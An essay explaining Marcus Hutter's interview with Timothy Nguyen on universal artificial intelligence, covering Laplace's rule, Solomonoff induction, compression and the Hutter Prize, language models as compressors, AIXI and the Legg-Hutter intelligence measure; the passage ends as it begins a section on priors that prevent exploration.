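# Timothy Nguyen's Cartesian Cafe interview with Marcus Hutter on universal artificial intelligence

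## The interview and the ideas it starts from

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would learn and act in a world it knows nothing about beforehand. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has worked on it since 2000. Part of the theory is about predicting what comes next, and with what probability, from everything observed so far. The rest is about how an agent should use those predictions to collect the most reward. The core theory sets aside limits on computing time and memory in order to give people who build real systems an exact ideal to approximate.

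On 10 May 2024 the mathematician Timothy Nguyen released a video conversation with Hutter about this theory. It runs three hours and two minutes and is an episode of Nguyen's podcast, *The Cartesian Cafe*, where host and guest write formulas and draw pictures on a whiteboard as they talk.

Both men came to AI from physics. Nguyen earned a doctorate in mathematics at MIT, then spent some years on quantum field theory and gauge theory, the mathematics behind modern particle physics, before moving to machine learning in industry in 2017. HowTheLightGetsIn, a festival of philosophy and music, lists him as a researcher at Google DeepMind, where Hutter also works. Hutter has a doctorate in physics and further degrees in informatics, all from Munich, according to AIML (2025), an Australian machine learning institute that hosted one of his lectures. He is also a professor at the Australian National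 University and founded the Hutter Prize, which pays for new records in compressing Wikipedia text.

The conversation draws on two books. Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) joined two largely separate bodies of theory: decision theory, which covers how an agent should act in an environment it already knows, and algorithmic information theory, which covers prediction in an unknown environment by an observer who does not act. Hutter, Quarel and Catt call *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) both a prequel and a sequel. It explains the prerequisites more gently, but is harder where it covers the twenty years of results since the first book. Hutter's list of publications, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, gives the episode as the video for the 2024 book, so it is fair to treat the episode as an overview of that book.

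The episode's page, The Cartesian Cafe's *Marcus Hutter* (2024), divides the conversation into three parts. An introduction of about 18 minutes covers Hutter's biography, the prize and an overview. "Universal Prediction" lasts a little over an hour and a half and moves from coin tossing to Solomonoff induction, a scheme for predicting with every computable hypothesis at once. "Universal Agents" fills the remaining 70 minutes or so and introduces AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. Apart from the video, the public record consists of a description, this timed chapter list and a few suggestions for further reading. The chapter list has no item on safety, which Hutter discussed in a talk that November.

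### Predicting a coin

Laplace's rule is the longest item on the chapter list, at 22 minutes. If a coin may be biased and ten tosses have produced nine heads, written as 1s, and one tail, written as a 0, the rule estimates the probability that the next toss will be a 1.

The obvious method, which uses the frequency so far and gives 9/10 here, can go badly wrong on short records. Ollivier points out in *Laplace's rule of succession in information geometry* (2015) that a forecaster who trusts the frequency and has seen only tails gives heads a probability of zero. After a single toss of an ordinary coin, this method already rules out the side that didn't come up.

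A Bayesian forecaster treats every possible bias of the coin as a hypothesis and gives each one a prior, which is the weight it carries before any data arrive. Suppose the coin can only be one of three kinds, landing heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With no reason to favour any of them, the forecaster gives each a prior of 1/3, so the average prediction for heads is 1/2. If the first toss comes up heads, the 3/4 hypothesis should then weigh three times as much as the 1/4 hypothesis, because it made that outcome three times as likely. The new weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the average prediction rises to 7/12, or about 0.58. This weighted average is called a Bayesian mixture, and each hypothesis contributes to it in proportion to how plausible it was at the start and how well it has predicted since.

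Laplace's rule is what this procedure gives when every bias between 0 and 1 is in play and the prior spreads evenly over all of them. Hutter, in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a set of course slides that shares its title with the 2005 book, derives it as follows. Call the bias θ. A particular sequence with *a* ones and *b* zeros has probability θ^a(1 − θ)^b. Averaged over all values of θ, that comes to

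a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

which is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence. To predict the next toss, divide the mixture's probability for the sequence with one more 1 on the end by its probability for the sequence as it stands. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

(a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

or, in words, (ones + 1)/(tosses + 2). Hutter's example is the sequence 1101. The mixture gives it probability 1/20 and gives 11011 probability 1/30, so the forecast for another one is 2/3, a little more cautious than the frequency of 3/4. Nine ones in ten tosses give 10/12, or 0.83. The forecaster behaves like someone who had seen two extra tosses before starting, one of each kind.

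Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and so put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. Hutter's slides also list three other possible answers. One is that the probability of a sunrise is undefined because nobody has ever run an experiment on tomorrow's sun, another is that it is 1 because the sun has always risen before, and the third is that it can be worked out from the sun's age, size and temperature. Hutter concludes that, whatever the justification, we predict a sunrise with high probability.

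The rule gives much weaker assurance over longer forecasts. After *n* sunrises in a row, it puts the chance of a further *m* without a break at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so 5,000 years of unbroken sunrises give only about even odds on the next 5,000. The hypothesis that the sun *always* rises has probability zero however long the record grows, because a prior spread evenly over a continuum puts no weight on the single point θ = 1. Hutter counts the ability to confirm such universal laws among the advantages of Solomonoff's method over most classical priors. Statisticians are still working on the case where every trial so far has succeeded. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) treats Laplace's answer in that case as unsatisfactory and seeks a replacement outside the usual Bayesian approach.

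The interview then turns to the KT estimator, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, which replaces the even spread with a prior proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). This prior favours strongly biased coins over nearly fair ones. Averaging as before gives (ones + ½)/(tosses + 1), as if the forecaster had already seen half a toss of each kind. Nine ones in ten tosses now give 9.5/11, or 0.86. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which Hutter wrote with Joel Veness and three others, uses the estimator inside the predictor of a working agent, where it has the advantage that each new bit takes only one small multiplication to process.

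Is 0.83 or 0.86 the right answer? Nothing in the ten tosses can decide it, because the two forecasters saw the same data and differ only in what they assumed beforehand. The disagreement does not last, though. Here are the two rules on records in which nine tosses out of ten are ones:

| Ones / tosses | Frequency | Laplace's rule | KT estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 10 | 0.9 | 0.833 | 0.864 |
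| 90 / 100 | 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.896 |
| 900 / 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.8992 | 0.8996 |

Each tenfold increase in data cuts the gap between the Bayesian prediction and the best-fitting model's prediction to roughly a tenth. Ollivier shows that the same pattern holds for a wide family of statistical models, where the gap usually shrinks in proportion to one over the number of observations.

So the prior matters less and less as data accumulate, as long as it gives some weight to every value of the parameter, which Ollivier's result assumes. Data can correct a lopsided prior, but they can't add a hypothesis that the forecaster left out. The forecaster who allowed only three kinds of coin could watch a million tosses, nine in ten of them heads, and would still end up predicting heads with probability 3/4, the closest hypothesis on the list.

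### Programs and complexity

That condition is the reason for going beyond coins. Given the sequence 010101…, Laplace's rule will keep predicting a one with probability close to 1/2, because a coin's bias can't capture the alternating pattern. Hutter makes the same point in his slides with a string of digits beginning 14159265. Based on frequency alone, each digit should appear about a tenth of the time, but anyone who recognises the decimals of π can predict the next digit far more accurately.

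Taking every infinite sequence of zeros and ones as a hypothesis leaves nothing out, but the prior then has to favour some sequences over others. If all sequences are equally probable, half of the weight that survives any observed beginning goes to continuations with a 1 and half to continuations with a 0. The forecast is therefore 1/2 after every possible history, and the forecaster never learns anything. A uniform prior does work when the hypotheses are the possible biases of a coin.

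Occam's razor is the traditional advice to favour simple explanations. People apply it without noticing. Asked to continue 1, 2, 3, 4, nearly everyone says 5, although the formula i⁴ − 10i³ + 35i² − 49i + 24 also produces 1, 2, 3, 4 and then gives 29. But what is simple to one person may be complicated to another. To avoid depending on taste, Hutter's theory uses a definition from computer science, by which something is simple if a short program can produce it.

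The program is written for a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. A head moves along a tape, reads a symbol, and follows a fixed table of rules for what to write, where to move and which rule to use next. A universal Turing machine can run any program. Given a description of another Turing machine and that machine's input, it produces the same output as that machine. Hutter compares this to an ordinary personal computer running an interpreter for the programming language Lisp. The computer isn't a Lisp machine, but with the interpreter it can do everything a Lisp machine does.

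The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal Turing machine output x. If a string of a million binary digits is "01" repeated half a million times, a program much shorter than the string can print it. The program needs only an instruction to print "01", an instruction to repeat, and the number 500,000, which takes 19 bits to write down. If the million digits come from tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program is much shorter than the string itself, so the best available program is roughly "print the following" with all million digits attached.

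The "almost certainly" comes from counting. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, and each program outputs at most one string. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a million digits can therefore have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. A string can look random and still have low Kolmogorov complexity. The first million binary digits of π show no obvious pattern, yet a short program computes them.

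K depends on the choice of universal machine, but only up to a constant. A program that produces a string on one machine will also produce it on any other universal machine if an interpreter is added. The interpreter's length does not depend on the string, so it hardly matters for long enough strings, though it can matter a great deal for short ones. Hutter's own exercises ask students to show that for *any* string, there is some universal machine on which its complexity is a single bit. The answer he wants is that such a machine is not "natural", and he suggests counting a system as natural if its interpreter on an agreed reference machine is small, say under 100,000 bits. He acknowledges that this is an assumption and not a theorem. A 100,000-bit correction is small for a string of many millions of digits but enormous for a record of ten coin tosses.

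There is also no program that computes K for every string. If there were one, a second program could use it to find and print the first number whose complexity is at least a billion bits. The second program would need only the K-calculator, a search loop, and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits to write. If that made it longer than a billion bits, a larger number could replace the billion and add very little to the program's length. With a large enough number, the program would be shorter than that many bits, yet it would print a number that by definition has no program that short, which is a contradiction. One can still approach K from above by running more programs for longer and keeping the shortest one found so far that prints the string. The estimate eventually reaches the true value, but nobody can tell in general when it has.

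### Agents and environments

The last part of the interview moves from forecasters who only observe to agents whose actions affect what happens next. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires predicting the weather but doesn't change it, whereas a chess player's moves change the rest of the game. An agent and its environment, which is everything the agent interacts with, take turns. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to make the total reward as large as possible. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history of actions, observations and rewards so far. Rewards may be very sparse. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of chess with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. An agent that considered only the next reward would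 have no reason to prefer one opening move to another, so a good policy has to take later rewards into account.

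## Solomonoff induction and compression as a measure of intelligence

A Bayesian forecaster can't learn a pattern that none of its hypotheses describes. Admitting every possible sequence doesn't help unless the prior favours some of them. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff dealt with both problems by admitting every hypothesis that a computer program can express and giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Nguyen and Hutter reach his scheme about 80 minutes into the interview.

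### The prior

A hypothesis here is a rule that assigns probabilities to sequences, such as "a coin that lands heads two times in three". If the shortest program for the rule is K bits long, the rule gets a prior weight of 2^(−K). Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit hypothesis starts at 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one at about one in a million. Programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) divides by that sum so that the weights add up to exactly 1, which never lowers a weight. Hutter presents the scheme as a compromise between Occam's razor and Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations.

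The interview also covers a second form of the prior. Feed a universal Turing machine fair coin flips in place of a program. The prior probability of some data x is then the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Coin flips produce any particular 10-bit program with probability 1/1,024, so data that a short program can print are much more probable than data that need a long one. Hypotheses can also involve chance. For example, the first flips might spell out a program that simulates a biased coin, and later flips then supply the randomness it needs. The flips spell out a program for a hypothesis of complexity K with probability about 2^(−K), which is why the two forms give much the same predictor. The predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x), the same division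 that produced Laplace's rule.

### A limit on total error

How fast does this predictor learn? Call the true source μ, its prior weight w and the mixture ξ. The mixture's probability for a sequence x is a sum over all hypotheses, and one term of that sum is w·μ(x). The other terms can't be negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x)

Dividing and taking logarithms gives

ln μ(x) − ln ξ(x) ≤ ln(1/w)

A forecaster's log-loss on a symbol is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that symbol, and the losses add up along a sequence because the probabilities multiply. The left side is therefore the mixture's total extra loss compared with a forecaster who knew the true source all along. It never exceeds ln(1/w), however long the sequence. With Solomonoff's weights, ln(1/w) is at most K ln 2, so for a source with a 100-bit description the extra loss is at most about 69 nats, the unit of log-loss for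 natural logarithms.

The last step converts the limit on log-loss into a limit on squared error. If the true probability of a 1 is p and the forecast is q, a standard inequality shows that the expected extra loss on that symbol is at least 2(p − q)². The expected squared error, summed over all time, is therefore at most half of 69, or about 35. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, state the limit as K ln 2, without the half, because they count the error on both symbols. With a limit of 35, the expected number of forecasts that miss by 0.1 or more is at most about 3,500, out of infinitely many.

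The same inequality holds for any list of hypotheses. For the three kinds of coin described earlier, with a prior of 1/3 each, the total extra loss is at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats. A continuous range of biases is harder because each individual bias has zero prior weight. Laplace's forecaster gives *n* heads in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), so if a coin always lands heads, the forecaster's extra loss after *n* tosses is ln(n + 1). This loss grows without limit, but it is only 13.8 nats after a million tosses.

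The argument is even simpler if the data come from a program that uses no randomness. If the predictor always guesses the symbol it finds more probable, each wrong guess eliminates programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The true program, N bits long, always survives, so the remaining weight never drops below 2^(−N), and there can be at most N wrong guesses. Grau-Moya and colleagues give the example of a program that generates an endless film. After fewer than N errors, they write, the predictor would get every later bit right. It could not know which error was the last, though.

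### Three objections

*The choice of machine is arbitrary.* The weights depend on the universal machine, as K does. The length of an interpreter caps the difference, which is the usual reply to this objection, but the cap is too loose to help with short records. A 100,000-bit interpreter raises the limit on total squared error by about 35,000, which is too high to constrain the error on a few thousand observations. Hutter and his colleagues concede in a review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), that the choice can matter in practice. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that nearly any computable way of drawing random programs, not only fair coin flips, gives a universal prior equivalent to that of some other machine. This makes it easier to favour humanly interesting programs, but it also means that universality alone can't single out one prior as correct. *Hierarchical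 Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a further prior over the machines, which also has to be chosen.

Nobody can compute the prior, and no computable predictor can match Solomonoff's. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always prints the symbol it considers less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, so Solomonoff's predictor eventually learns it, while the computable predictor is wrong at every step. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* cites a stronger conclusion by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, that no computable approximation has any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor.

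Hutter's reply is that an ideal can guide approximations without being computable itself. How well that works depends on where the approximation is tested, as Li and Teng show. Suppose an approximate predictor's total log-loss, averaged over data drawn from the mixture, is η bits worse than the mixture's own. In a world of complexity K, its summed squared error is then at most a constant times

K + η·2^K

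For K = 30 and a shortfall of a thousandth of a bit, the first term is 30 and the second is about a million. Errors on the scale of the second term can really occur. For example, we can take an opening that the mixture considers very improbable and alter the predictor so that it guesses 50/50 for a long stretch afterwards. In a world that always begins with that opening, the predictor fails for the whole stretch. But the opening is so rare that the added error, averaged over worlds according to the prior, is only of order η. An approximation that predicts typical data very well can therefore still do terribly in rare worlds.

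*The true source might not be computable.* Assuming that it is computable is a weaker assumption than it sounds, because it allows for random events as long as a program can compute their probabilities. Even if the assumption fails, the inequality from the derivation still holds on any data with any computable forecaster in place of μ, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out. If some weather model fits into ten million bits of code, the total log-loss of Solomonoff's predictor will never exceed the model's by more than ten million bits, however the weather is really generated. The predictor still keeps up with the best program, though it may no longer converge to the true probabilities. I think this is the most satisfying of the three replies, because it drops the assumption altogether.

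### Why prediction is compression

A good forecaster can store data in less space. With the right code, a symbol to which the forecaster gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so less likely symbols take more bits. A symbol takes 0.15 bits at p = 0.9, 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 3.3 bits at p = 0.1. A thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten therefore fit into about 470 bits on average, less than half the 1,000 bits needed to store each toss as one bit.

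Arithmetic coding achieves this almost exactly. Sender and receiver run the same predictor. They start with the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it into one piece for each possible next symbol, sized in proportion to the symbol's predicted probability. The sender keeps the piece for the symbol that occurs, divides it according to the next prediction, and so on. Delétang and colleagues use the word AIXI as an example. The letter A, with a probability of 0.45, narrows the interval to between 0 and 0.45, and I, with a probability of 0.6, narrows it to between 0.09 and 0.36. At the end the sender transmits a short binary fraction that lies inside the final piece, here 0101010. The receiver repeats the divisions and reads off the letters. Probable sequences end in wide intervals, which take few digits to identify.

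Conversely, one can turn a compressor such as gzip into a predictor by appending each possible next symbol to the data and compressing the result. Each extra bit of compressed length halves the symbol's probability. With an ideal compressor, which always finds the shortest program, this method would give Solomonoff's predictor.

The limit of 69 nats on extra loss equals 100 bits, so a file coded with Solomonoff's predictor is at most 100 bits longer than one coded by someone who knows the source. Those 100 bits are the space it would take to send a description of the source first. The equivalence also applies to large language models, because developers who train them to minimise log-loss on the next piece of text are training them to compress.

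### The Hutter Prize

Hutter launched the Hutter Prize in 2006. Contestants compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia, and must be able to restore it exactly. The prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, gives the aim as "reducing the slippery concept of intelligence to hard file size numbers". Compressing text means finding regularities in it, which is hard. Because Wikipedia is a broad sample of what people know, a program that compresses it better than earlier programs probably has to be smarter.

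The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it. The program must run in under 50 hours with less than 10 GB of memory. An entry has to beat the record by at least 1%, and each 1% improvement earns €5,000.

Vladimir Ivanov set the current record on 24 July 2026 with 100,424,672 bytes, about a tenth of the original, and won €37,300. Contestants cut the total by 5% between 2019 and 2024, and three winning entries in June and July 2026 cut it by another 9%.

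Winning programs resemble Bayesian mixtures. They run many small predictors and combine their predictions, giving more weight to those that have done well on similar text. *cmix-obias*, which held the record for five days before Ivanov's entry, builds on earlier programs of this kind and adds a small pretrained neural network whose weights take up 23,002 bytes.

### Language models as compressors

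Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter, paired language models with an arithmetic coder and tested how well they compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. The models processed the data in chunks of 2,048 bytes, while the ordinary compressors below worked on the whole file. Chinchilla 70B is a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, trained primarily on text. The small transformer, a neural network of the same general type, was trained only on a tenth of the Wikipedia file. The figures are compressed sizes as a percentage of the original.

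| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with the model's size counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Small transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla also beat the specialised formats PNG, which compressed images to 58.5% of their original size, and FLAC, which compressed speech to 30.9%. It had no training on images or sound as such, so it must have picked up their regularities from the 2,048 bytes in its context. The small transformer failed to do this and more than doubled the size of the images. If the parameters are counted as part of the compressed output, however, Chinchilla turns one gigabyte of text into 140 gigabytes.

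In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for a size at which a pretrained network saves more space than it takes up. According to the 2026 review, networks of up to 20 million parameters can beat standard compressors on a gigabyte of data even when their own size is counted, but only on kinds of data they were trained on. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data appears somewhere between 20 million and a billion parameters, and the review lists where it appears as an open question.

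### Language models as imitators of Solomonoff induction

Nguyen and Hutter spend about four minutes discussing whether a neural network can learn Solomonoff's predictor itself. Grau-Moya and colleagues, again with Hutter, had published an attempt that January. It relies on the fact that when training sequences come from many sources, the predictor with the lowest possible average log-loss is the Bayesian mixture over those sources, weighted by how often each occurs. So if the sources are random programs, a perfectly trained network would be Solomonoff's predictor.

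The team wrote a small universal programming language with seven instructions and generated random programs in it. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and trained networks on the outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long. Larger networks predicted better, and all the networks beat a rough benchmark computed from the lengths of the programs, which they couldn't see. Transformers trained on these outputs also did somewhat better than chance on unrelated algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string.

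A separate experiment used simpler sources, in which each symbol depended on a varying number of earlier ones. Context tree weighting is an exact Bayesian method for predicting such sources, and the largest transformers matched it. They broke down on sequences four times as long as those in training, whereas the exact method works at any length. The researchers say they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

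The reverse experiment starts with models trained on ordinary text. A one-week project from June 2025 tested GPT-2 models, from 2019, on predicting 10,000 outputs of random programs, written as comma-separated zeros and ones. They did almost as well as a transformer trained specially for the task and much better than simple statistical models. But the special transformer had only about a tenth of the training that Grau-Moya and colleagues gave theirs, and larger GPT-2 models didn't consistently beat smaller ones. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. The GPT-2 result is compatible with that, but equally compatible with the models predicting well by some other method.

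Ozelim and Zenil published a stricter test in August 2026, *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language with five instructions. From the results they calculated exactly what a bounded version of Solomonoff's predictor would forecast after each example. They then gave the same examples to language models in 105 configurations, including frontier systems. The best answered 92% of the questions correctly. But of the 46 configurations whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the exact forecasts than a baseline that treats every next keystroke as equally likely. Larger models gave more correct answers but came no closer to the exact forecasts. The models also lost one task they had already solved for every two they gained, while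 the exact predictor lost one for every nine.

I wouldn't read this as a refutation, because the prompts never described the language or its prior, and a model whose prior favors human-made patterns can reasonably give different forecasts. The arbitrary-machine objection applies here too, this time with a measurable effect. But the test does undercut any inference that a model assigns Solomonoff-like probabilities because it answers correctly. In their 2026 review, Hutter and his coauthors regard language models as among the most practical approximations to the ideal so far, and say that the remaining gap is still large.

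### From compression to intelligence

The case for treating compression as a measure of intelligence can be set out in four premises:

1. To compress data well, a program has to find regularities in them.
2. A program that compresses well also predicts well.
3. The regularities in a broad sample of human writing include much of what people know about the world, so predicting it well takes understanding.
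4. Predicting well is a large part of acting intelligently.

If all four hold, smaller files mark progress towards general intelligence. The second premise is a theorem. The others are open to dispute.

The first premise fails for a program that already contains the text. A decompressor with a copy of Wikipedia inside could "restore" it from an empty file. This is why the prize counts the program's size, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), which links language models' test scores to how well they compress text, accepts that strictly one should count the parameters as well. But the rule favours small models on small files. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an undated essay, calculates that a model which is a terabyte larger than its rival, and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text, breaks even only after 800 terabytes, so it could not win on a one-gigabyte file. The essay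 would drop the size rule and have models predict future edits to Wikipedia, since they can't have memorised text that doesn't exist yet.

The rule also doesn't have to exclude large networks. Sender and receiver can each train the same network from scratch as the data arrive, so that only the training script counts towards the size. In 2021 the programmer Fabrice Bellard reported that a 56-million-parameter transformer had beaten a leading conventional program on enwik9, although it used a graphics processor, which the prize's rules don't allow. The right way of counting depends on the question, since the prize measures how much a small program can learn from one gigabyte, while Chinchilla's 8.3% measures how much a finished model has already learned.

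On the third premise, Fraser (2026) notes in the talk *The Hutter Prize* that winning programs often exploit Wikipedia's markup and formatting conventions, and that nobody knows how much of their success comes from syntax, meaning or layout. A one per cent gain in compression could come from any of the three. Chinchilla's results on images and speech are better evidence for general ability, because nobody had tuned the model to those files.

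Another objection is that a compressor doesn't do anything. Hutter informally defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the prize's page claims only that compression is "closely related" to intelligence. The 2026 review describes a benchmark on which the frontier models of the time could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly but still played it badly. Later models may well close that gap. A deeper problem concerns cause and effect. Suppose a model is trained on the records of doctors who prescribe a drug only after a positive test, but the records leave out the test. When the model prescribes the drug, it treats its own prescription as evidence that the patient tested positive, and acts on that. This inference is correct for the doctors' records, but relying on it to treat patients is dangerous. The review describes a remedy by the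 researcher Pedro Ortega, in which only the world's responses change the weights of the hypotheses, and the agent's own actions are treated as choices that carry no evidence. Ortega has proved error limits for such a predictor, but nobody has yet tested it in practice.

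## AIXI and Hutter's account of AGI and superintelligence

AIXI, which Hutter first described in 2000, extends Solomonoff's method from predicting what an environment will do to choosing actions. It calculates how much reward each course of action would bring in every environment that a program can express, then takes the action with the highest weighted average. Nguyen and Hutter start discussing AIXI a little over two hours into the interview.

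### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. In cycle k of a life that lasts m cycles, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ over oₖrₖ of … max over aₘ of Σ over oₘrₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ over q of 2^(−length of q)

Here *a* stands for an action, *o* for an observation and *r* for a reward. An observation and its reward together make up a percept. "Arg max" means the action that gives the largest value.

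The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over every program q that outputs the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when a universal Turing machine runs it with the actions a₁ to aₘ as input. Each such program is a candidate for the true environment, weighted by length as in Solomonoff's prior. AIXI learns by dropping programs that contradict what it has already seen. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. The rest of the formula alternates between averaging over possible percepts and picking the best action. These steps follow the order of events, so each later action can depend on the percepts before it.

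Suppose only two environments are possible, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Action A gives a reward of 1 in both. Action B gives 0 in the first environment and 3 in the second. With one step left, A has an expected reward of 1 and B has 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the agent takes A.

With three steps left, the agent tries B first. If B gives no reward, which has probability 0.8, the agent knows it is in the first environment and takes A twice, for a total of 2. If B gives a reward of 3, the agent takes B twice more, for a total of 9. The expected total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4, compared with 3 for taking A every time. The formula contains no separate reward for curiosity. Trying B lowers the expected reward on the first step by 0.4, but what the agent learns raises the expected reward over the next two steps by 0.8. An agent that had to fix all three actions in advance couldn't use this information,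 so its best plan would be to take A three times.

The interview also distinguishes the Bayes-optimal policy from the policy that is optimal for the actual environment. In the first environment, the agent that tries B collects 2, while an agent that knew which environment it was in would collect 3. AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning no policy has a higher expected reward given the prior, but a policy made for the actual environment can still do better there.

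### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Hutter turned the same idea into a definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total, which keeps the sum finite.

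AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. A policy's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across environments. This sum equals the policy's expected reward in the mixture of those environments, which AIXI maximizes. In the small case, the policy that tries B first scores 3.4, the same number the planner had already calculated. The measure also grew out of an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. "AIXI is the most intelligent agent" is therefore close to a restatement of the definition, and whether the definition captures intelligence remains an open question.

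The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. An agent that merely records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since many environments have some such regularity. An agent that looks two steps ahead does better still. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates this with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward on every step, while climbing gives none until the ride down, which gives a much larger one. An agent that considers only the next reward climbs only by accident. It is unclear where humans would come on this scale, and Legg and Hutter suggest that the human score might not be especially high, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

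The measure doesn't depend on how an agent works inside. A gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough, and Legg and Hutter accept this. They also leave efficiency out of the measure. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, its smaller brain wouldn't make it more intelligent than the human.

Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor is more contentious. They imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player keeps each note by saying yes, but is shot for saying yes in the 13th round. Yes is still the intelligent answer in that round given the first twelve, so a definition of intelligence has to reward what usually works, and Legg and Hutter take "usually" to mean in simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the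 link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. However, there are infinitely many environments, so no weighting can treat them all equally, and a critic who drops the simplicity weights has to propose others.

Nobody can compute the score exactly either, because it depends on K. One can estimate it by testing an agent in randomly generated environment programs, although Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that building a practical test this way is not straightforward. The measure clearly defines what counts as general ability. However, its ranking of agents can depend on the choice of universal machine, which is a more serious weakness for comparing agents than the difficulty of computing the score.

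### From AGI to ASI

The episode's description calls AIXI a mathematical incarnation of AGI. About half a minute of the conversation corrects this. According to the episode's chapter list, ASI would be a more appropriate term.

Hutter's earlier writing had not separated AGI from superintelligence. In 2012 he defined the AI problem as building systems that can solve a wide range of problems thought to require human-level intelligence. He then offered AIXI as the mathematical solution and called it "super intelligent". But an agent that no other can outscore is not at the human level in any useful sense. By November 2025, AIML's biography for his lecture described his books as a theory of super-intelligent machines, with "ASI" in brackets.

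*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) refines the correction. The report first appeared in June 2026, and Legg and Hutter are among its fourteen authors. It defines AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually everything people do. For example, an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. A system that only matched human experts across the board would fall between the two definitions.

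The 2026 report defines universal AI through AIXI and places it at the end of this continuum, as the limit that better and better ASIs approach. Since AIXI is incomputable, any ASI that someone builds will fall short of it. In the 2024 episode, by contrast, ASI was the better label for AIXI itself.

AIXI's position at the top needs qualifying because AIXI is a learning method that starts out knowing nothing. Hutter wrote in 2012 that a robot with an AIXI brain would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training algorithm. For a comparison with a *trained* model, AIXI should first be given the same training data. Even then, a specialised method may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is only certain to have an advantage once the set of tasks is broad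 enough.

The idea of a continuum also depends on the universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a prior that puts 99.9% of its weight on an environment where the first action determines whether the agent gets full reward forever or none. Under that prior, every possible policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. They need only a large difference between AGI and ASI, which a reasonable prior would presumably provide. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee a smooth path from one to the other, and they add that real systems may be far better at some tasks than at others.

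### Priors that prevent exploration

A bad choice of universal machine causes Solomonoff's predictor to make only a limited number of errors, because it keeps receiving data whatever it predicts. But an agent's actions affect the data it receives, so a bad prior may never be corrected.

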